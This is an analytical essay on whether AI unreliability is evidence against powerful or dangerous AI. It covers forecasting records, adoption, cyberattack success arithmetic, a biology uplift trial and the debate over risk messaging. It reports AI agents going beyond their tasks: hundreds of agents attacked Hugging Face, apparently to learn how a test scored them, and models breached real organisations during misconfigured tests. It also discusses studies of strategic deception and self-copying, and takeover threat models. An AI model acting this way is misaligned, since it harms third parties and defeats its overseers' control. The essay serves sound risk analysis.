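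Self-driving cars are a good test of this idea because their developers have been trying to remove rare failures for well over a decade. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, which became Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public eight years later, in part of the Phoenix area. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none in 2020.

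Early self-driving cars could handle ordinary traffic in good weather, and most of the remaining work was on unusual situations. Human drivers are also hard to match on safety. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a car that drives a million miles without killing anyone may still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

Waymo did eventually make serious failures rare. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. However, Waymo chose where to drive, and the distance was too short to show much about deaths, since average American drivers would have caused fewer than one over that many miles.

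Someone who cited the cars' errors in 2019 would have been right to reject Musk's date but wrong to rule out driverless taxis. The example is a reason to expect some kinds of AI to arrive years later than forecast, but a weak reason to think they will never arrive.

How far the comparison applies to a forecast depends on whether anyone can catch the mistakes. A car gets only one attempt at each junction, whereas a programmer can test an agent's code before using it. AGI as the panel defines it would have to cover jobs such as air traffic control, where a mistake can have immediate consequences, so long delays seem likely there. More of a superhuman AI researcher's work could be tested, but agents are less reliable at some parts of AI research than others. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs,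 but in only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, accept that AI methods may improve quickly but expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing a method from developing products and spreading them through society. The later stages depend on people and institutions, which "you can't just speed along by purchasing more chips", as a summary in the law journal Jotwell puts it. A hospital that wants AI to set drug doses first has to learn how the system fails, and this should take longer when the possible failures are more serious.

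Slow adoption can also hold back the technology. Narayanan argues that models can't get much further by learning from the internet and now need to learn by doing. He gives the example of a self-driving company, which discovers what its cars handle badly by putting them on the road but can safely add more only as failures become rarer. He also cites estimates that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

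These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon transform hospitals or courts, but they don't apply equally to all forecasts. People are slow to adopt AI for dangerous uses partly because regulators, courts and insurers penalize carelessness. Without comparable constraints, they can adopt it very quickly. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. A company can use AI to build better AI before hospitals trust it. And slow adoption isn't a reason to do without oversight if oversight is one of its causes.

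*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. The objection is sound, but it doesn't give a reason to expect the pace to change.

### Capability has risen while errors persisted

AI's recent progress in mathematics is hard to reconcile with the view that unreliable systems can't become powerful. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks his own and others' forecasts. In August 2025, he estimated that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

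Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, although formal validation could take several years.

Agents hardly became more consistent over roughly the same period, so capability can improve without much improvement in consistency. Errors like today's therefore seem quite likely even if powerful AI is on the way, and by Bayes' rule this makes them weak evidence against its arrival.

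But unreliability matters unusually little in mathematics. A wrong proof does little harm if someone or something can catch it, so a model can make hundreds of attempts. Results from ordinary work are less dramatic. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight.

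Naam cites company data like these against *AI 2027* and similar forecasts, and argues that the gap between forecast and reality is growing. Agents that fail at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks are not ready to replace researchers, but the success rate on those tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Progress slower than the forecasts is a reason to move the dates back. If the failure rate stopped falling, we would have reason to doubt the forecasts altogether.

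### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. In spring 2026, the same panel expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before that survey closed.

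Other forecasts of test scores were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. After reading a few dozen forecasters' explanations, the post's author guesses that some of them ignored the existing trend and pointed to how hard the test seemed. That reasoning resembles inferring future weakness from present errors, and it failed here on hacking, an ability that matters a great deal for how much harm AI could do.

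Forecasts of AI's effects on work have often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions with a settled outcome. Only one came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site collects the most publicized predictions, so one success in five isn't a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true. Todd is less critical of AI company leaders and thinks that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

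*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's leap from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Yet Lifland and colleagues now calculate that the speed-up from AI doing AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. That calculation depends on METR's partly unpublished evidence from Anthropic.

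Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate how quickly it would replace workers. This is roughly what we would expect if capability improves faster than reliability, since an AI can pass a test with one good answer but would have to be right all day to replace a radiologist. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters underestimated revenue growth in 2025. Customers have therefore been willing to pay for unreliable systems sooner than expected.

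It isn't obvious from the record which group to trust either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasting questions from 2022 and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. A run of underestimates also doesn't show that the next forecast will be too low. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* that the AI100 study, a five-yearly review by an international panel, concludes that few people predicted where AI would be today. But the study also warns that training models with ever more data and computing power is running into limits on both.

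### Weak evidence of dangerous behaviour

A sceptic could accept these points about capability and still point out that researchers have found little firm evidence that AI systems escape human control. In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies for *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The studies covered eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other computers. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

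They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, though it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or imitating a pattern that the prompt suggested. They rated self-copying "speculative" because one study supported it and one counted against it. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", but more generous scoring could have reversed that result.

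"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of disaster. Uuk and colleagues add that their verdict does not limit what more capable systems might do, since the studies cover only models available up to mid-2025. That is correct, but the weak findings are still relevant. If good tests for deception had repeatedly found none, we would have some reason to expect less of it in the next generation of similar models.

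Most of these tests couldn't have given such a clear answer. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, and for the most dangerous abilities a realistic test may be too risky to run. If researchers would get weak evidence whether or not the danger was real, that evidence should hardly change the mind of a sceptic or of someone who fears loss of control.

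The way the studies were selected slightly strengthens the sceptic's case. Uuk and colleagues chose some studies because they had been influential, and striking results attract more attention than studies that find nothing. Even so, the selected studies produced no strong evidence of any of the dangerous properties. Three of the six researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause in AI training, so they had no obvious motive to play down the danger.

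The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened too late for the review to cover. It is better evidence than a staged test would be that agents can go outside their task and affect real computers, though it is only one incident.

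## How can a system that often fails still do great harm?

A system that often fails can still do great harm if it needs only one success among many attempts, or if its failures themselves cause the harm. Unreliability protects people mainly when a harmful plan depends on many steps all succeeding, or when one failed attempt would reveal the plan.

### One success in many attempts

Suppose an agent breaks into a computer network in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success (pass@10), which is all a thief needs, is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The chance that all ten succeed (pass^10) is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, so an employer who needed ten correct results in a row couldn't use such an agent.

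A real test in April 2026 produced the same success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten runs.

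Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, however, because an agent that fails against a target once will often fail again for the same reason. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's records, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, would expect about 60% if runs were independent and their chance of success depended only on the agent and the length of the task. Part of the gap therefore comes from some tasks being harder than others of the same length. Whatever the cause, someone who has failed several times against one target should expect the next attempt to have a lower chance of success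 than the average.

The table compares three invented agents. Each succeeds in 30% of its attempts across 100 networks, but their successes are spread differently. The percentages in the table are for ten attempts on one network picked at random.

| Agent | At least one success | Ten successes |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 30% chance against every network | 97% | 0.0006% |
| Always beats 20, has an even chance against 20, never beats 60 | 40% | 20% |
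| Always beats 30, never beats 70 | 30% | 30% |

So retries can help much less than the simple formula implies. This protects the owner of a particular network more than it protects network owners as a group. A criminal who doesn't care whom he robs can attack ten different networks once each, and with any of the three agents he has at least a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same dependence makes agents more useful to honest employers than they would be if their attempts were independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. On average, the ordinary 50% horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. For an agent with an ordinary horizon of 12 hours, the four-attempt horizon would be roughly five hours.

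### Rare errors in large numbers

AI can also cause large losses without any attacker, simply because people use it so much. The expected loss from its errors is

actions × failure rate × share of failures uncaught × loss per uncaught failure

The figures below are invented, and they show how the total can rise while the failure rate falls.

| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 1 million | 50 million |
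| Failure rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Share of failures uncaught | 50% | 80% |
| Loss per uncaught failure | $100 | $500 |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $40 million |

The failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was, which alone would have cut the expected loss to $100,000. But the other three factors together rise 400-fold (50 × 1.6 × 5), so the loss rises 40-fold. These changes could easily happen together, since people tend to give a more accurate system more work and more important work, and reviewers may catch fewer of its errors. A falling failure rate reduces total harm only when it falls by a larger factor than the other three together rise.

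The later system can still be worth using despite its larger total loss. Its expected loss per action is lower, at 80 cents instead of $1. If each action also saves its user $5, the later system produces a net gain of $210 million a year, compared with $4 million for the earlier one. The total loss matters because the larger it is, the more money better checking can save. If reviewers of the later system caught half of the failures instead of a fifth, losses would fall by $15 million a year.

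Expected loss also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Suppose the later system works perfectly except for a 0.2% chance each year that a faulty update makes every action fail. With the same checking and the same loss per failure, the expected loss is still $40 million, but the loss in the bad year is $20 billion. Fifty thousand copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the same morning, which rarely happens with fifty thousand clerks.

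The harm from a single failure depends mostly on what the system controls, as Marcus argued about "mediocre AI". In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues apply this to nuclear weapons. They argue that AI is more likely to kill huge numbers of people by accident if it is flawed than if it is superintelligent. They point out that the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* needed only a simple program on a tape.

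### When failure gives people warning

Richards and colleagues are much less worried about a superintelligent system that sets out to exterminate people. Such a system would still depend on people to mine its metals, make its chips and maintain its power stations. It could do without them only if the whole economy were automated, including physical work, and robotics is advancing far more slowly than software. To kill people directly, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues call these stages "checkpoints", because people would see them coming and could intervene.

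The argument is fairly strong against sudden extinction, but it covers less than it may seem to. The botnet that Amodei fears would run on existing computers, so it could do enormous damage without reaching any of these checkpoints. People can also see a checkpoint and go through it anyway, for example because a rival country is automating its weapons. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. They reply that the best defence is to deal with the scams and falsehoods that AI already produces. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that the defence would work against a much better manipulator.

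Failed attempts can give warning too. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure exposes the attacker with probability d and ends the campaign. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before exposure is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose an attacker succeeds on 30% of attempts and can keep trying until a failure exposes him. His chance of eventually succeeding is 30% if every failure exposes him, 46% if half of them do, and 81% if one in ten does. This limits what we can infer from Mythos Preview's three successes, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

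Unreliability gives even more protection against a plan with many steps that must all work the first time. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.3 completes ten steps about six times in a million. At 0.9 it completes them 35% of the time, and at 0.99 it completes them 90% of the time. Greater reliability therefore makes such a plan more dangerous, even though it makes ordinary accidents rarer.

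### Whether early failures are safer than late ones

If AI is going to fail badly, it may be better for it to fail while it is still weak. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne build an argument against safety measures on this idea. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling. Giving it to her means she will probably die from the fall rather than break a few bones.

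The version for AI has four premises:

- AI will certainly have a serious safety failure.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to give up, and they find it hard to solve. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the argument is no reason to tolerate smaller errors, such as chatbots inventing court cases. It also doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions, such as sterilising a scalpel, which doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

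The argument covers only the first failure, and one of Cappelen and colleagues' own examples shows why this matters. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack will hit the town instead, but saving it is obviously right if the later attacks will happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they reply that the destruction of the village might lead the town to improve its security. On their figures, even a small effect would be enough, because making each later attack about half a percentage point less likely would save slightly more lives on average than were lost in the village.

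Much therefore depends on whether people learn from an early disaster, and on whether they could have learned the same thing with less harm. The July attack on Hugging Face did little damage, yet it helped change Amodei's mind about the pace of AI. If people can learn this much from small failures, they have less reason to let a large one happen. But LeCun drew quite a different lesson from the same attack, so people can see the same warning and still disagree about what to do.

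Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, both prevent a fall and soften it. But they expect safety to lag behind eventually because, unlike destruction, it requires precision. They compare safety to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas great power does plenty of damage even when used at random. Their claim about destruction holds for deleting files or crashing a power grid, but much less for making a biological weapon, which requires a long series of delicate steps.

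### Whether wrong advice stops a novice

Researchers have tested whether AI can make an amateur dangerous most directly in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly assigned half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off.

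Of the 77 people with AI, four completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The participants with AI did tend to get further, and on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, more participants succeeded with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

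So few people in either group finished that the trial can't rule out that AI made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are still evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025.

Unreliability seems to be part of the explanation. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner, but their orders were correct about as often as everyone else's. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the researchers, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In a separate analysis of the participants'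 chats, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, researchers from SecureBio and RAND also found frequent bad advice, and they suggest that the novices' lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle.

Retrying also helps much less here than in hacking. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attempt worked, but a novice may spend days on a procedure before learning that it failed, and may still not know which piece of advice was wrong.

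Models' errors are probably less of an obstacle to people who know more biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It also cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though all the tasks were done on a computer. Hindustan Times reports that in a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices may have used older models, but some of the gap probably arose because they couldn't recognise a good answer.

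More recent evidence is limited. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection compares how well its own model and Kimi K3 help novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but the sample was small and included one extreme result, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

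### Skilful agents outside their task

In the biology trial, errors made the models less useful for a dangerous task. In the security incidents of 2026, agents were skilful enough to do harm but went beyond their assigned tasks. This kind of failure is a scope violation, an action no one had authorised the agent to take.

METR's August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test would score them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

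These agents could be dangerous without being reliable hackers. METR also reported that the agents in the July attack had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so one agent's discovery could help all the others. In a group like this, the chance that at least one agent succeeds matters more than each agent's success rate.

METR's finding about the scoring partly fits both Amodei's view that the July attack was a case of misalignment and LeCun's view that the sandbox failed. The operators had made the score matter, but they presumably didn't want the agents to attack another company to learn about it. In the Anthropic cases, whoever set up the tests may be partly to blame, since a badly configured test can give an agent a real target when its instructions describe a simulated one. The agent could then commit a serious breach while doing exactly what it was told.

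The practical disagreement is about whether capable agents would respect a boundary that people had set up properly. We can't settle this from the incidents alone, because they became news only after something had gone wrong. We would also need to know how often agents reached a boundary and stopped.

### Random and systematic failures

If agents fail in random ways, their mistakes are unlikely to add up to a campaign against anyone. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether failures become more or less random as models take on harder problems. They used a standard formula from statistics:

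error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 3 grams too heavy on average, and its readings have a variance of 16. Its mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, 9 + 16 = 25, so variance makes up 64% of the error. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence". At 0%, a system always goes wrong in the same way, and at 100%, its errors have no consistent direction.

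Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 models programming problems and questions about science and AI safety. In most experiments, each model attempted each item at least 30 times. In every setting, failures became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even when a model repeated the same question, its longer attempts were more erratic than its shorter ones, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their failures were at least as random.

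Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This is some evidence against the more elaborate takeover scenarios, which require an agent to keep to one plan for a long time. But error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. If a model's total error falls from 100 to 20 while the random share doubles from 40% to 80%, the random error still falls from 40 to 16.

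Systematic failure doesn't require a goal either. A model that gives the same wrong date for a battle every time has an error-incoherence of zero, but this isn't evidence that it is plotting. The test also required tasks with a known right answer, so it could hardly detect a model with hidden aims.

Hägele and colleagues identify a more serious limit. They believe the training objectives were essentially right for the tasks they tested. If developers train a model towards the wrong objective, its random errors may shrink as it improves while the error in the objective remains. The July attack may be an example, since hundreds of agents went wrong in the same direction, apparently because of how the test scored them. But the agents were also in contact with one another, so the 700 of them amount to far fewer independent examples.

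The two kinds of failure need different checks. If two agents each miss 10% of faults at random, they both miss the same fault only 1% of the time. If they miss the same 10% because they are copies of one model, the second agent catches nothing that the first missed. Averaging answers also works well against random errors. Hägele and colleagues found that variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. But averaging helps only before an agent acts. A company can average ten answers about whether to delete its database, but averaging won't restore the database once an agent has deleted it.

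## Does warning about one kind of risk draw attention from the other?

Checking today's chatbots and preparing for much more powerful systems both take money, expert staff and political time. Many critics complain that warnings about future catastrophe take these resources away from present problems. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on public arguments about risk, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Experiments give little support to the idea that such warnings draw public attention away from present problems. Their effect on budgets and laws is harder to test, and the existing evidence is poor.

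### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned such complaints into an argument with explicit premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk, which they take to mean the risk of human extinction, has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
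- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them.

Both premises are empirical. Each effect in the first requires evidence that the pattern exists and that talk of extinction caused it. The second is guaranteed only if people have a fixed amount of attention for AI. They could instead worry more about AI overall and less about something else, such as house prices.

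Swoboda and colleagues find most of the argument unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the dangers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about present problems such as deepfakes.

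These examples show that present harms still get attention, but not that they get as much as they would without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also cite steady or growing public interest in AI ethics, but that interest might have grown faster without such talk. A critic doesn't have to show all four effects, since any one could cause some distraction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

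### What alarming headlines do to public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the main experimental test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

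One group read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across groups.

Participants rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the average ratings.

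| Rating | Scale | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, only three of these changes remained statistically significant: the two in the first row and the +0.18 below them. The fall of 0.42 points narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. It is the only result that looks like distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment, whose result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

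Narayanan, who expects AI's effects to arrive slowly, has publicly given up the distraction argument. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he says he changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi's study came out. He distinguishes distraction in individual opinions, which the study tested, from distraction in the coalitions that lobby for policy, and he thinks events have supported neither.

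Mowshowitz calls the experiments "rather definitive", which is too strong. Participants could rate every danger highly, but a parliament has to divide limited time among bills. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, likewise concludes that the result leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

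*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose only three of 24 areas of AI risk as their greatest worries for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by centralised power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%, so even the most popular got only about twice that. Overreliance and unsafe use, the area closest to the argument from present unreliability, came eighth among these concerns but only twentieth when specialists rated severity. Talk of catastrophe had evidently not stopped experts from worrying about it.

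Tests of campaign messages suggest that talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract it from current problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the strongest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a research firm ran with conservatives and liberals in summer 2026. The message that worked with both combined the two arguments in chronological order, beginning with current problems such as lost jobs, moving on to the July attack on Hugging Face, and ending with future catastrophe. A few focus groups can't show how well this message would work on the public, but these participants did not seem to find the two arguments incompatible.

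### Money and laws

Philanthropic spending gives the distraction argument more support. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated donor list, reports that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and expected to spend $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy expected to increase its spending from $60 million to $350 million. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a programme on issues such as work, education and democracy. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, they committed $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, which is a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

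But a large gap doesn't show that one side took money from the other. Humanity AI is only one programme, and some "AI safety" grants pay for work on current models. If Coefficient Giving had not feared AI, it might have spent the money on global health rather than on reducing algorithmic bias. The foundations launched Humanity AI more than two years after warnings of extinction became front-page news, so those warnings had not stopped donors from funding work on other problems. Better evidence of distraction would be a funder that cut its grants for work on present harms to pay for work on future ones.

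The evidence from legislation is also ambiguous. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and argue that speculation in this field hinders regulation of present harms. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023, and that Bengio later chaired a group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These examples show that people who warn of catastrophe have influence, but neither shows that a law on present harms failed as a result.

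Bareis and colleagues also cite the California bill that Newsom vetoed, though Swoboda and colleagues use it as evidence for the other side. The bill passed the legislature, which shows that forecasts of catastrophe can take up lawmakers' time. But one of Newsom's objections was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. That objection is close to the distraction argument, and it helped to defeat a bill about future risks.

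Narayanan says that campaigners against present harms and campaigners against future ones have often benefited from each other's work, for example in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks that concern about present harms has damaged the case for preventing catastrophe, because it made the word "safety" toxic to the Trump administration. He offers no data for this, so his claim is about as well supported as the opposite complaint, that warnings about future risks draw attention from present harms. Rules for present and future risks can also conflict even when attention is not scarce.

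### Whether warnings advertise the product

Another complaint is that warnings about AI's future power work as advertising. A company that says its product might one day overpower humanity is also telling investors and generals that the product is extraordinary.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Marcus argues that people who said AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. In his account, their forecasts gave developers "free publicity", made them rich, and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to national survival. He suggests that this is partly why Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, reacted so aggressively when Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers weak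 and full of loopholes. Marcus fears that governments will use unreliable models in war, escalate a conflict by accident, and perhaps cause thousands or millions of deaths.

Marcus's mechanism is plausible, because officials who overrate a tool are likely to trust it with too much. But he gives little evidence that warnings of catastrophe led them to overrate it. Companies also advertised their models directly, and hundreds of millions of people used them, which would have interested a defence ministry even without such warnings. Marcus and the other signatories of the 2023 letter also asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", so on his own argument the letter was publicity too.

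An October 2026 essay in Prospect responds to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The essay says journalists hardly questioned these claims because they assumed that the people who make a technology know it best. It argues that AI's promoters and those who fear it "both ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power", while the press ignores critics or treats them as token sceptics. It also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and warns that regulations built around "a future fantasy" lose sight of who holds power now.

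A warning can help sales and still be true. Burglar alarm companies profit from news of burglaries, but we find out whether burglaries are rising by counting them. If Hubinger's estimate is roughly right, the danger is enormous regardless of who benefits from his warning.

Profit affects how far we should trust a warning when we can't check the evidence. If an employee would say that AI is terrifyingly powerful whether or not it was, we learn very little from the announcement. So *Prospect*'s complaint has some force against estimates that rest on an insider's authority, but almost none against results that outsiders can reproduce. Swoboda and colleagues add that exaggerating the danger would be a risky way to sell AI, since it invites regulation. That is a fair point, although a reputation for power probably helps AI companies more than a reputation for causing cancer would help a tobacco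 company.

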